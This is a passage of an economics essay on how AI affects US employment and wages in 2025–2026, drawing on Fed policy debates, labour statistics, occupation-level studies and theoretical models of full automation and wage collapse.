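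The late 1990s are a good precedent. The Fed under Alan Greenspan let unemployment fall to about 4%, well below most estimates of the natural rate at the time, and inflation stayed low because productivity was growing fast.

Fornaro and Wolf object that automation can raise productivity and still require higher prices for a while. Rugaber reports another objection from Philip Jefferson, the Fed's vice chair, who said in November that permanently faster productivity growth could increase firms' demand for funds and so raise interest rates, even if inflation fell. Jefferson and Warsh could both be right about inflation and still disagree about the right interest rate. Levin (2026) writes in *Warsh's AI optimism may box him in at the Fed* that Warsh's argument is about the long run, while AI is adding to inflation now.

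Warsh has moved some way towards his critics' position. At the Fed's annual conference at Jackson Hole in August, he judged the labour market to be consistent with full employment and said that the Fed should focus mainly on prices (Warsh, 2026, *In Our Time*). He left open whether AI would complement workers or compete with them. The Fed raised rates in September, for the first time since 2023. In October, Warsh called the surge in AI spending a "shock" that was affecting demand before supply.

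In his most recent major speech on the subject, on November 16, he again said that growth could rise well above its long-run average. But he spent more time than before on the risks, including widespread job losses and a fall in share prices that could raise unemployment. He did not mention inflation. Two days later, ABC News' *Fed minutes* (2026) reported that nearly all Fed officials expected to raise rates again in December.

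So the optimistic theory had not led to lower interest rates by the end of 2026. A task force that Warsh set up is studying the matter. The Federal Reserve's *Productivity and Jobs* (2026) page lists its leaders as the investor Marc Andreessen, the Microsoft executive Asha Sharma and the Stanford economist Charles Jones, who is on leave at Anthropic. All three know the technology well and have ties to companies that gain from optimism about it.

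### Do tight labour markets drive productivity?

The economist J. W. Mason argues in *Thank Full Employment, Not AI, for Rising Productivity* that full employment raises productivity, reversing the usual order of cause and effect. When workers are scarce and wages rise, firms adopt labour-saving methods they had previously ignored, and people move from less productive employers to more productive ones. On this view, a central bank speeds up productivity growth by keeping unemployment low, and one that is too cautious may never find out how fast the economy could have grown.

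Mason relies partly on the economic historian Gavin Wright, who found that US wages accelerated before productivity did in both the 1920s and the 1990s. Shops had known about barcode scanning and electronic payments for years, but adopted them widely in the 1990s, when staff became hard to find.

Mason's other evidence is the weak recovery after 2007. Before the recession, the Congressional Budget Office expected employment to grow by 6% over the following ten years, and it did. Yet output in 2017 was 10% below earlier forecasts, so the whole shortfall was in output per worker. Mason blames weak demand, which is probably part of the cause, but US productivity growth had already slowed by about 2005, before the recession. Wright himself does not claim a general law, since rising wages in the 1970s mostly produced inflation.

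Mason's argument is encouraging about automation, because machines introduced because staff are scarce do not put anybody out of work. It also means that stimulus creates fewer jobs than it seems to. Mason describes a model by Servaas Storm and C. W. M. Naastepad in which an extra 1% of output raises output per worker by about 0.4%, so employment grows by only 0.6%. A government that wanted 1% more jobs would need about 1.7% more output, and would have to keep stimulating the economy after it had begun to look healthy.

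### Could cheap money speed up automation?

Low interest rates bring in customers, but they also make machines cheaper to own. Suppose a machine costs $100,000 and loses 15% of its value each year. It costs a firm $20,000 a year at an interest rate of 5%, and $17,000 at 2%. If the machine replaces $18,000 worth of labour a year, the rate cut makes it worth buying.

In an earlier paper, *Monetary Policy in the Age of Automation*, Fornaro and Wolf (2021) build a model around this effect. A lasting cut in interest rates raises employment at first, because firms need time to install machines. Later they automate more, which raises output per worker. Employment may end up higher or lower than before, depending on whether sales or output per worker rises faster. Government spending can have the same result, with firms meeting the extra demand mainly by automating.

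The model allows two kinds of full employment. In one, interest rates are high, firms use few machines, and everyone has a job because wages are low. In the other, interest rates are low, firms use many machines, and strong demand keeps everyone employed at high wages. A central bank that kept interest rates high to protect jobs from machines could push the economy from the second kind to the first. Workers would keep their jobs but be poorer, perhaps permanently.

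The side effect is therefore a better argument for making stimulus large enough than for avoiding it, because too small an expansion might pay for the machines without bringing in enough customers. The side effect may also be weak for AI. Barr notes that firms have historically written off computer chips over three years. For equipment that loses a third of its value each year, cutting interest rates from 5% to 2% lowers the yearly cost by only about 8%, compared with 15% for the machine above.

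### How many jobs does a dollar buy?

In January 2010, with US unemployment near 10%, the CBO compared several forms of stimulus in *Policies for Increasing Economic Growth and Employment in 2010 and 2011*. The table gives its rough estimates in job-years. A job-year is one full-time job for one year.

| Policy | Job-years per $1 million |
|---|---|
| Payroll tax cut only for firms that expand their payroll | 8–18 |
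| Payroll tax cut for all employers | 5–13 |
| Infrastructure | 4–10 |
| Payroll tax cut for employees | 3–9 |

A general cut in income taxes ranked last among the options, because much of the money would go to well-off people who would save it. Owen Zidar's *Tax Cuts for Whom?* (2019) later found the same pattern in American data since the Second World War. Tax cuts for the bottom 90% of earners were associated with faster employment growth, while those for the top 10% had little effect.

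The CBO's ranges are wide because it was working from models and earlier research. Studies of the 2009 stimulus used actual results, comparing states that received more money with states that received less for reasons unrelated to their economies. Daniel Wilson (2012) estimated about 8 jobs per $1 million after one year. Gabriel Chodorow-Reich and colleagues (2012) estimated 38 job-years per $1 million of federal health care money, which reached state governments quickly and helped them avoid layoffs and tax rises. In a review of this research, Chodorow-Reich (2019) estimated about 20 job-years per $1 million, or $50,000 per job-year.

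Public investment tends to start slowly, and building work uses a lot of machinery. Marian Moszoro (2021), in a study of 41 countries for the International Monetary Fund, found that $1 million of infrastructure spending directly created only 3 to 7 jobs in rich countries. This figure excludes the jobs created when the builders spend their wages, as well as the lasting value of the road or school, which may be the better reason to build it.

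Hiring subsidies do well in the CBO's table because they pay for jobs directly, but much of the money is wasted on hires that firms would have made anyway. If a firm that normally hires 20 people a year gets $5,000 for each new worker and hires 22 instead, the government pays $110,000 for two extra jobs. Paying only firms that expand avoids some of this waste, but it also rewards firms that were already growing.

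The best evidence for hiring subsidies comes from France, which temporarily subsidized the hiring of low-paid workers in very small firms during the 2008–2009 recession. In *The Effectiveness of Hiring Credits* (2019), Pierre Cahuc, Stéphane Carcillo and Thomas Le Barbanchon found that the subsidy raised employment without raising wages. But they attribute much of its success to its being unexpected and brief, and estimate that a permanent subsidy would cost far more per job where wages can adjust. This weakens the case for using subsidies against automation, which could go on displacing workers for decades.

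Sweden's experience is more encouraging. In *Payroll Taxes, Firm Behavior, and Rent Sharing*, Emmanuel Saez, Benjamin Schoefer and David Seim (2019) studied a cut in payroll taxes for young workers from about 31% to 15% of pay. The cut stayed in force for years and raised youth employment by two to three percentage points. Young workers' take-home pay did not rise relative to that of slightly older workers, so they became cheaper to hire. But the firms that saved most raised pay for all their workers, young and old, so part of the benefit went into wages.

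All of these figures would be lower in an economy like that of late 2026. The Fed sets one interest rate for the whole country, so its response does not show up in comparisons between states. In 2009 the Fed was holding rates near zero and did not want to offset the stimulus. In 2026 it was raising rates to slow spending, and would probably have raised them further in response to a large tax cut. In that case, the government would have borrowed heavily to create few additional jobs.

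Automation would also reduce the number of jobs that each dollar of extra spending supports. If labour receives 60% of each extra dollar of sales and a job pays $60,000 a year, $1 million of extra sales supports ten jobs. If machines do most of the additional work and labour receives only 20%, it supports about three. The government can slow this decline by spending on services such as home care or teaching, where most of the money goes on wages. A tax cut lets households choose what to buy, and they may well spend the money on things that machines make.

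## Has AI already separated growth from employment?

American output grew at an annual rate of 3.4% in the third quarter of 2026, but employers added an average of only 48,000 jobs a month in the year to September. *The AI boom hits its 'final stages' as Anthropic goes public* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that economists at Goldman Sachs call this "jobless growth". It looks like what people who doubt that growth alone can restore employment have predicted, but hiring can be slow for several reasons, and each should show up differently in the statistics.

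| | AI replaces workers | Fewer people are available to work | Customers spend too little |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Keeps growing | Grows more slowly | Grows more slowly |
| Output per worker | Grows faster | Changes little | Often grows more slowly |
| Unemployment | Rises, mostly in occupations exposed to AI | Stays flat or falls | Rises in most occupations |
| Pay growth | Slows in exposed occupations | Speeds up | Slows |

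These causes can also operate together, and the American figures for 2026 do not fit any single column.

### How many new jobs are enough?

Break-even payroll growth is the number of jobs employers have to add each month to keep the unemployment rate steady. It depends on how fast the labour force is growing, so it can change a lot without any change in technology.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates that the population aged 16 and over grew by 128,000 in October 2026. About 61.9% of people in that age group were in the labour force, and 95.9% of the labour force had jobs. If the share in the labour force stays the same, employment has to grow by about 76,000 a month to keep the unemployment rate steady. But that share tends to fall as the population ages. If it falls by 0.1 percentage points a year, employment has to grow by about 54,000 a month, and if it falls by 0.3 points, by about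 10,000.

Published estimates of the break-even figure cover a similar range. Lichtenberg cites a Morgan Stanley estimate of about 50,000. He also cites Federal Reserve economists Seth Murray and Ivan Vidangos, who think the labour force may have stopped growing in 2026, which would put the figure near zero. According to the Dallas Fed research mentioned earlier, it was about 250,000 in 2023.

A gain of 48,000 jobs a month would therefore have meant rapidly rising unemployment in 2023, but in 2026 it was roughly enough to keep the unemployment rate steady. The rate fell from 4.5% in November 2025 to 4.0% a year later, according to J News Network's *U.S. Payrolls Fall 6,000 in November as Hiring Stalls, BLS Reports* (2026). In the earlier jobless recoveries, by contrast, unemployment kept rising for months.

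The loss of 6,000 jobs in November is too small to show a change of direction. A monthly change in payrolls has to be about 122,000 to be statistically significant, so this loss is not statistically distinguishable from the 90,000 gain forecasters expected. Revisions can also be large. The bureau first reported a gain of 29,000 jobs for September, then raised it to 60,000, then cut it to 3,000.

### Is output per worker growing faster?

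The table below compares late 2025 with late 2026.

| | Late 2025 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate, November | 4.5% | 4.0% |
| Unemployed people, November | 7.8 million | 6.9 million |
| Labour force participation rate, November | 62.5% | 61.8% |
| Average working week in private firms, October | 34.2 hours | 34.4 hours |
| Total hours worked in private firms, October (2007 = 100) | 115.9 | 117.4 |

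The participation rate for 2025 comes from NAM's *Labor Participation Edges Higher as Employment Ratios Slip*. Most of the apparent fall probably reflects January's new population estimates, because the bureau reports little net change between January and October.

Hiring was even weaker in 2025 than in 2026. Payrolls changed little over 2025, according to Trading Economics' *US Economy Adds 64K Jobs in November*. In the 12 months to October 2026, they grew by an average of 67,000 a month, up from the 48,000 reported a month earlier, mainly because October 2025 had dropped out of the average. Payrolls fell by 140,000 in October 2025 because government employment shrank by 153,000, while private employment rose slightly. A shrinking public sector therefore explains some of the weak job growth.

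David Kelly of J.P. Morgan Asset Management calculates that two years of 2.3% growth should have produced about 155,000 jobs a month. That would have raised employment by about 1.1% a year, so his calculation relies on output per worker growing by about 1.2%. The economy actually added 48,000 jobs a month, which raised employment by only about 0.4% a year and implies that output per worker grew by about 1.9%.

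Kelly mainly blames the reversal of immigration policy, which has left employers with fewer people to hire. This is a good explanation for the slow hiring, but it doesn't explain the growth. An economy short of workers would normally produce less than expected, yet the American economy grew by 2.3% a year, so something must have raised output per worker.

AI is one possible explanation. Another is the effect Mason describes, in which firms find ways to save labour because staff are scarce. A third is longer working hours. Total hours in private firms rose by about 1.3% between October 2025 and October 2026, because firms added staff and lengthened the working week. If output grew by 2.3% in that year too, output per hour grew by only about 1%, no faster than in the 2010s.

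This estimate is rough because the bureau rounds the working week to a tenth of an hour, so the true increase could be from 0.1 to 0.3 hours, and because output includes the public sector, which these hours exclude. Still, it is a reason not to attribute the whole gap between output and employment to automation.

Pay growth has slowed, which a shortage of workers alone would not be expected to cause, because employers competing for scarce staff tend to raise pay faster. Average hourly earnings rose by 3.0% in the year to November, down from 3.7% in the year to January. Rainey quotes an economist who calls the November figure the slowest growth in more than five years. Most likely, the supply of workers and the demand for them both weakened, but supply weakened more, so unemployment fell.

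Demand for workers can weaken for reasons other than AI. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) describes the loss as a sign that employers may be reacting to high interest rates and inflation. Researchers have to look at particular occupations to find an effect of AI.

### The missing white-collar jobs

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and the group RAISE US estimated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had if its pre-pandemic trend had continued. Irwin and Brown (2026) report in *1m+ missing jobs* that there were about 31.9 million such jobs, compared with 33.4 million on the 2005–2019 trend. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs.

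The researchers think firms are declining to hire these workers rather than laying them off. They caution that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap.

Slower growth of the labour force is another reason for caution. The trend projects white-collar employment at its old rate of growth, but employers in every occupation have had fewer new people to recruit. The fall of 700,000 is stronger evidence than the gap of 1.5 million because it does not depend on the trend.

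Despite the fall, the economy as a whole gained about 3.7 million jobs over the same period. Growth was still creating jobs, but they were different jobs, which are little help to an accountant who does not want to become a nurse.

Official data for the past year look somewhat better. Professional and business services, which include law, accounting and consulting, added 269,000 jobs between October 2025 and October 2026. The information industry, which includes publishing and some software firms, lost 33,000 between August and October. These figures count jobs by industry rather than occupation, so they include a consulting firm's cleaners but not a hospital's accountants.

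### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best-known evidence that AI is affecting employment comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). It uses records from ADP, a payroll company, to follow between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could speed up or take over.

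Employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. It grew by about 10% in the other three groups. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with the other groups. That shortfall was 15% in data to July 2025.

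Older workers had no comparable shortfall. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4%, compared with 6% for the whole sample. Growth in these occupations may have stalled since. Richardson's *Canaries Dashboard* reports that employment in highly exposed occupations rose by only 0.1% in the year to July, compared with 1.1% in the least exposed.

Firms were hiring fewer young workers, not dismissing them faster. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do a task for them. In occupations where people mostly use it to help with a task, employment was flat or rising, especially for experienced workers.

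The main question is whether AI caused the gap, since exposed occupations also differ from others in many other ways. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested how much of the gap some of these differences could explain. The table compares employment growth for 22- to 25-year-olds in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, at firms with records going back to 2018.

| Differences between occupations that the estimate allows for | Gap in employment growth (percentage points) | Standard error |
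|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | 3.6 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | 4.1 |
| Working from home | −15.2 | 4.6 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | 5.3 |
| All three | −8.0 | 5.7 |

Researchers normally treat an estimate as clearly different from zero only if it is at least about twice its standard error. Only the first three of the five estimates meet this threshold.

Controlling for education may remove part of AI's real effect. Language models are good at what people learn from textbooks, so occupations that require a degree may be losing young workers because of AI. But the losses could also have another cause, such as employers hiring too many graduates in 2021, and these estimates do not separate the two.

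Another objection concerns timing. Iscenko and Millet (2026) found that vacancies in the most exposed occupations peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before the release of ChatGPT. They argue that employment fell later because firms had stopped replacing people who left. This could well explain how the gap began, but it does less to explain why the gap was still widening in 2026, four years after vacancies peaked.

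Even if AI caused the entire shortfall, the effect on total employment would be modest. People aged 22 to 25 are less than 10% of the ADP sample, and about 57% of them worked in exposed occupations in 2022. Losing 21 of every 100 of those jobs would reduce total employment by at most 1.2%, before counting those who found work in less exposed occupations.

The ADP sample contains few small firms, and the gap is smaller in national surveys. The Dallas Fed found that the share of employed young workers in the most exposed occupations fell from 16.4% in November 2022 to 15.5% in September 2025. Workers aged 20 to 24 are about 9% of the labour force, so the decline amounts to less than 0.1% of the labour force.

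Many young people who miss out on an exposed job also seem to find another. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used the official household survey to study unemployment from June to August 2026, when many new graduates start looking for work. Recent graduates' unemployment did not rise significantly compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but were not looking makes the rate almost two percentage points higher, but this broader rate did not rise significantly either. These results are consistent with the payroll study, because a graduate who wanted to write software but works in a café counts as employed.

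### Are people taking longer to find work?

*Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026), a study for the Cleveland Fed, found that unemployment has risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among young workers. These workers were taking longer to find new jobs, but they were not losing jobs faster than others. So far, AI seems to have lowered the job-finding rate (*a* in the earlier formula) without raising the rate of job loss (*d*).

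In *Aggregate or Structural?*, Richmond Fed economists Borovičková and Macaluso (2026) estimated how much this matters nationally. They grouped people by how exposed their occupations were and how consistently they had worked, and compared how quickly each group left unemployment between July 2023 and March 2026. Exits from unemployment slowed most for people with steady work histories in exposed occupations. But they are a small share of the unemployed, so they account for at most a third of the overall slowdown. People in less exposed occupations account for about half.

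Borovičková and Macaluso conclude that AI is driving the structural part of the change, which is plausible but goes further than their evidence. They infer AI's role from differences between occupations and use a measure of exposure that predates ChatGPT. They also count people who gave up looking for work as having left unemployment. Their finding about less exposed workers is better supported and suggests that most of the slowdown had other causes.

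Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, is more sceptical. He wrote in a July 2026 essay that he and his colleagues "don’t see significant impact of AI on the U.S. labor market". *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026) summarises his evidence. Unemployment was 4.2% in June, there were roughly as many vacancies as unemployed people, and unemployment had not risen more among workers whose tasks people often automate with Anthropic's model Claude. McCrory did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year.

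McCrory and Kaymak both compare unemployment between occupations but get different answers. One likely reason is that McCrory measures exposure by what people use Claude for, while Kaymak measures it by what AI can do. McCrory's measure is closer to what is happening in workplaces, but it covers only one company's product. He also works for that company, which has an interest in the answer, although its chief executive has been one of the most vocal people predicting mass unemployment.

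Both studies have difficulty measuring the effect on the people who may be most affected. The household survey classifies unemployed people by their last job, so it assigned no occupation to the 778,000 who were looking for their first job in October 2026. If AI mainly reduces hiring of new entrants, comparisons between occupations will miss part of the effect.

Other evidence suggests that skills had not become a general obstacle to hiring. Fortune (2026) reported in May that, according to Goldman Sachs, the mismatch between workers and available jobs was smaller than both when ChatGPT came out and before the pandemic. If AI were already making many people's skills useless, the mismatch should have grown.

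Effects on pay are equally unsettled. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a study for the investment firm Apollo, compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. It found a 6.7% decline in real wage growth in highly exposed occupations after 2023 but no effect on employment. This is almost the opposite of the Stanford result, which showed a change in employment but not in base pay. The decline was largest among low-paid service workers, whose pay had risen unusually fast after the pandemic, so it may partly reflect the end of that surge.

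### Layoffs and building sites

Layoffs that firms blame on AI attract more attention than slow hiring, but they are a small share of job losses. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 of these layoffs between May 2023 and October 2026, while American employers normally eliminate about 29 million jobs a year.

The pace has picked up, however. 余 (2026), in *人工智能正在改变美国经济增长与就业的关系* ("AI Is Changing the Relationship between Growth and Employment in the United States"), cites figures from the consultancy Challenger for the first ten months of 2026. Employers gave AI as the reason for about 121,400 planned job cuts, nearly 20% of the total. Total planned cuts, about 617,200, were 44% lower than a year earlier.

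These counts could be too high or too low. A firm with falling sales may blame its layoffs on AI because that sounds better to investors, while a firm that uses AI instead of replacing workers who leave will not appear in the figures.

Some large companies have grown while cutting staff. Meta's revenue rose by 26% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while its workforce shrank by 15%. Microsoft's revenue rose by 19% in the same period, and its workforce fell by about 5,000 to 223,000 in the year to June. But both companies were spending heavily on data centres, and the money they saved on staff helped to employ people elsewhere.

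Goldman Sachs estimated that data centres had raised construction employment by 319,000 jobs above its trend. Subtracting the 208,000 layoffs from that figure would not show whether AI has created more jobs than it has destroyed, because the two numbers measure different things. Many of the people laid off since 2023 have found other work, and the layoff count leaves out people whom firms would otherwise have hired. Few of the programmers who lost their jobs will have become electricians, and the construction jobs last only as long as the building boom.

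### Evidence from Denmark

Immigration, tariffs and federal job cuts disturbed the American labour market in these years, so evidence from another country is useful. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations, including software developers, accountants and customer service staff. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours to compare chatbot users with non-users before and after the technology arrived.

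Humlum and Vestergaard found that workers who used chatbots saved about 3% of their working time on average, but they found no effect on earnings or recorded hours in any occupation they studied. Their estimates rule out an average effect larger than about 1%.

The Danish study is more convincing than most of the American research because it measures actual use instead of estimating exposure. However, its data end in 2024, when chatbots mostly answered questions and drafted text. Since then, AI systems have become able to finish software projects that would take a skilled person a day or more, so the study provides little evidence about the technology that firms were adopting in 2026.

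### What would count as a separation?

The sceptics' claim concerns what growth can do after machines have displaced many people. With unemployment at 4.0%, the United States had not reached that point, so these years cannot show whether growth would bring the jobs back. They are evidence against the idea that growth and employment had already separated across the whole economy.

A moderate effect on total employment could still go undetected, because the household survey cannot reliably detect monthly changes of less than about 0.4%. Comparisons between occupations can detect much smaller effects, but they don't measure the net effect on total employment. If AI reduced the hiring of junior analysts and the savings paid for more care workers, the gap between exposed and unexposed occupations would widen even if total employment stayed the same.

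A slowdown would be more informative. Kelly expects output to grow by only 1.6% over the next four quarters, with hiring still near 50,000 jobs a month. For both forecasts to be right, growth in output per worker would have to fall back to about 1.2%. If it stayed at 1.9%, employment would shrink by roughly 40,000 jobs a month, and unemployment would probably rise even though the economy was still growing.

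## Would growth still create jobs if machines could do almost all work?

In all the recoveries described so far, employers who wanted to produce more needed people for at least part of the work. In his talk *The economics of transformative AI*, the economist Anton Korinek says that no economic law requires technology to create jobs. It has done so because the supply of workers limited production, and sufficiently capable machines could remove that limit.

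New tasks have so far replaced many of those that people lost to automation. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) gives a reason why this reinstatement effect might end. It divides work into very small tasks and treats new jobs as new combinations of them. Prompt engineering, the job of writing instructions for AI systems, is new, but it consists of deciding what one wants, writing it down, reading the answer and judging whether to try again. Once AI can do every task a person can, which is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), it can do a new job from the day somebody invents it, and the reinstatement effect ends.

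### Why people could keep their jobs anyway

Even if machines were better than people at everything, it might not make sense to use them for everything. The economics writer Noah Smith gives an example in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*. Suppose an hour with an AI doctor is worth $1,000 to patients and an hour with a human doctor $200. If the same computing power could do $2,000 worth of electrical engineering in that hour, its owner would give up $1,000 by using it as a doctor. The AI therefore does the engineering, and patients see the human. Economists say the human has a comparative advantage in medicine, meaning that the value of the other work given up is smaller when a person does it.

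The argument depends on machines being scarce for some reason that does not affect people. Computing power is one such reason, since it is scarce at present and people can work without it. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million of the most advanced AI agents at once. Working day and night, these agents would put in as many hours as roughly 160 to 850 million people working 34 hours a week. That is a lot of labour compared with the roughly 164 million Americans who have jobs, but far too little to do all the world's work. However, the same chips could run billions of agents if the models were smaller and more efficient.

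### How low could pay fall?

As firms add computing power, they put it to the most valuable uses first and then to less valuable ones. Suppose the value of the best alternative use of an hour of the AI doctor's computing power falls from $2,000 to $500. Twelve minutes with the AI, which does as much good as an hour with the human doctor, now costs $100, so nobody will pay the human more than $100 an hour. In general, an employer will pay a person no more than a machine would cost for the same work.

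The table continues the example for a doctor who needs at least $10 an hour to live on. The last column assumes that savings or benefits let the doctor refuse any job paying less than $25.

| Value of an hour of the AI in its best other use | Highest pay for an hour of the human doctor | With no other income | With savings or benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | $200 | Works | Works |
| $500 | $100 | Works | Works |
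| $100 | $20 | Works | Declines |
| $25 | $5 | Cannot live on the pay | Declines |

If most people had no income besides wages, nearly everyone might have a job at very low pay. If most had something else to live on, few would work, though the unemployment rate might still be low. Barnett (2025) points out in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* that comparative advantage means both sides gain from trade, but not that people can live on what they earn from it.

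Smith replies that AI will never become too cheap, because a richer society will keep finding more valuable things for it to do. That could happen, but Epoch AI finds that the cost of a given level of AI performance on five benchmarks has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, even though demand for AI grew enormously. If AI could do a $30-an-hour worker's job for $30 an hour and its cost fell that fast, it would cost about $2.30 an hour after one year. The benchmarks cover mathematics, science and games of skill, so they leave out much of what people do at work.

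### An economy that grows without needing workers

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out where such an economy would end up. (He sits on an advisory council at Anthropic.) He assumes that some finite amount of computing power can do any kind of work, with robots for the physical part, and that total computing power grows without limit. He also assumes that markets are competitive and that doubling both labour and computing power doubles output.

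He calls work a bottleneck if output cannot keep growing unless people or machines do more of it, or its value rises without limit. Producing energy and delivering goods are likely examples. Other work, perhaps including crafts, literature and hospitality, is supplementary because the economy can keep growing without more of it.

Machines end up doing some of every kind of bottleneck work, whatever people's comparative advantage. Suppose machines built power stations while people did all the repairs. The number of power stations would grow every year and the number of repairers would not, so repairs would soon hold everything up, and it would become profitable to move some machines to repairs. Trade theory allows for this, because a very large country trading with a small one may produce both goods itself.

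If all work is a bottleneck, the economy ends up with two simple equations:

output = A × (computing power + computing power needed to replace all workers)

wage = A × computing power needed to replace one worker

Suppose one more unit of computing power adds $1 of output a year, and it takes 60,000 units to replace a worker. Each worker then earns $60,000 a year, and 100 million workers earn $6 trillion. If computers also produce $6 trillion, the labour share is 50%. If computers produce $600 trillion, the labour share is about 1%, but each worker still earns $60,000, and growth no longer raises the demand for labour.

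Supplementary work might still be done only by people, but their pay would not keep rising either. If it rose above the cost of the computing power needed to replace them, firms would automate the work.

Restrepo is still fairly optimistic about wage levels. He shows that workers as a group cannot earn less than they would in an economy without AI. If they did, some of them could move to a zone without AI, go back to producing what they did before, and be better off. The argument fails if the zone needs land or energy that AI firms have made expensive, and it applies only to total wages, so individual workers could still earn less.

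Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) add in *Discussion* that workers could still lose in the move from today's partial automation to full automation. Restrepo's comparison starts from an economy with no computing power, but workers today earn more than they would without computers.

Wages do better if AI also does scientific research. In that version of the model, technology multiplies everything in the output equation, so wages grow as fast as technology. For example, if computing power grew by 20% a year and technology by 10%, output would grow by about 30% and wages by 10%, so labour's share of income would still fall towards zero.

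### A race between automation and capital

Korinek and Suh also study the years before full automation. They rank tasks by complexity and assume that machines can do every task up to a level that rises over time. Firms need both the tasks machines can do and those only people can do. As machines take over more tasks, higher productivity pushes wages up, while the displacement of workers pushes them down.

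The table uses their formulas for an economy with ten units of capital per worker, in which tasks are poor substitutes for one another. Output and wages are both 1 when machines can't do any of the tasks.

| Share of tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 80% | 7.3 | 6.6 | 91% |
| 85% | 9.5 | 6.0 | 63% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.6 | 14% |
| 91% or more | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

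Wages rise almost sevenfold, then fall by about 85% while machines take over the next tenth of tasks. Rising wages while machines take over the first four-fifths of tasks would therefore be poor evidence of what will happen during the last fifth. The final wage equals what people would earn without machines, so wages could collapse from the level workers had become used to without violating Restrepo's guarantee.

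More capital postpones the collapse. With 99 units of capital per worker instead of ten, people stay scarcer than machines until 99% of tasks are automatable. Growth can help workers this way as long as investment keeps up with automation and some tasks remain for people.

Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios.

| Scenario | Assumption | Output | Wages | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, and some always remain | Grows about 2% a year | Rise nearly as fast as output | Falls slightly |
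| Baseline AGI | Machines can do everything after 20 years | Growth reaches 18% a year | Rise a little, then collapse before year 20 | Falls towards zero |
| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do everything after 5 years | Growth takes off sooner | Collapse after about 3 years | Falls towards zero |
| Bout of automation | Machines take over many tasks quickly, but a long tail of harder ones remains | Grows throughout | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 | Falls, then partly recovers |

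By Korinek and Suh's figures, the wage in the two AGI scenarios ends about 64% below its starting level. But if some tasks always remain for humans, wages can keep growing as long as machines take over less than 18% of the remaining tasks each year. Whether human tasks ever run out matters more here than how fast machines improve, and nobody knows whether they will. Korinek and Suh think they might because the human brain has finite computing power.

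Neither this model nor Restrepo's predicts unemployment, because both assume that people work for whatever pay they can get. The effect on employment depends on how many people would refuse the pay on offer.

### Can automation pay for itself?

If workers' savings help finance automation, it could slow itself down by cutting their income. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, Edhan and Hellman (2026) define "breakaway" as the point at which the owners of machines and AI save enough to pay for further automation by themselves.

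Breakaway can come well before machines do everything. Further automation can bring breakaway closer even when it reduces output, because it also moves income from workers to owners. Workers' lost savings could slow automation, but this effect is probably weak in practice because most workers save little. In Fornaro and Wolf's model of a spending shortage, for example, workers save nothing, so automation never depends on their savings.

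In the paper's account, a job needs a person until machines can do all of its core tasks. If each job has five core tasks and tasks are automated at random, 41% of jobs still need a person when machines can do 90% of tasks, but only 5% do when machines can do 99%. Job losses therefore lag behind automation at first and later catch up quickly.

Average pay in the remaining jobs can hold steady or rise while total labour income falls towards zero. If 100 million people wanted work and there were only 5 million jobs, each paying $100,000, statistics on employees' pay would show high pay, but the average across everyone who wanted work would be $5,000.

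In this model, if capital receives a third of income, more AI raises workers' total pay as long as the elasticity of substitution between people and AI is below 3. This elasticity measures how readily firms replace one with the other when their relative costs change.

### Would bottlenecks protect workers?

Until machines can do all the essential tasks, the ones that still need people should become more valuable. If AI designed a hundred times as many drugs but only people could test them, drug companies would bid up the pay of people who run trials.

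This is a good reason to expect plenty of well-paid work during a partial transition, but a few bottlenecks would not protect everyone. If the remaining tasks needed only a small part of the workforce, other workers would train for them and push down the pay. In Korinek and Suh's example with ten units of capital per worker, wages collapse when machines still cannot do 9% of tasks. If other workers could not learn the remaining tasks, the few people who could do them would earn a great deal and everyone else would compete with machines.

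Thompson and colleagues doubt that machines can ever replace all human work, since some work, such as sport, is valuable partly because people struggle and achieve something. But they concede that the economy could keep growing without automating such work. Growth could therefore need few workers even without full automation.

### Scarce land and energy

People and AI both need energy and land. A shortage of either slows the spread of AI, but it also raises the cost of living. Smith accepts that his argument could fail for this reason. Horses kept their comparative advantage in pulling things after the car arrived, but the city land and keepers' time they needed had become more valuable elsewhere. He therefore favours limits on the land and energy that data centres can use.

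Barnett makes the point with a standard production function:

output = technology × labour^a × capital^b × land^c

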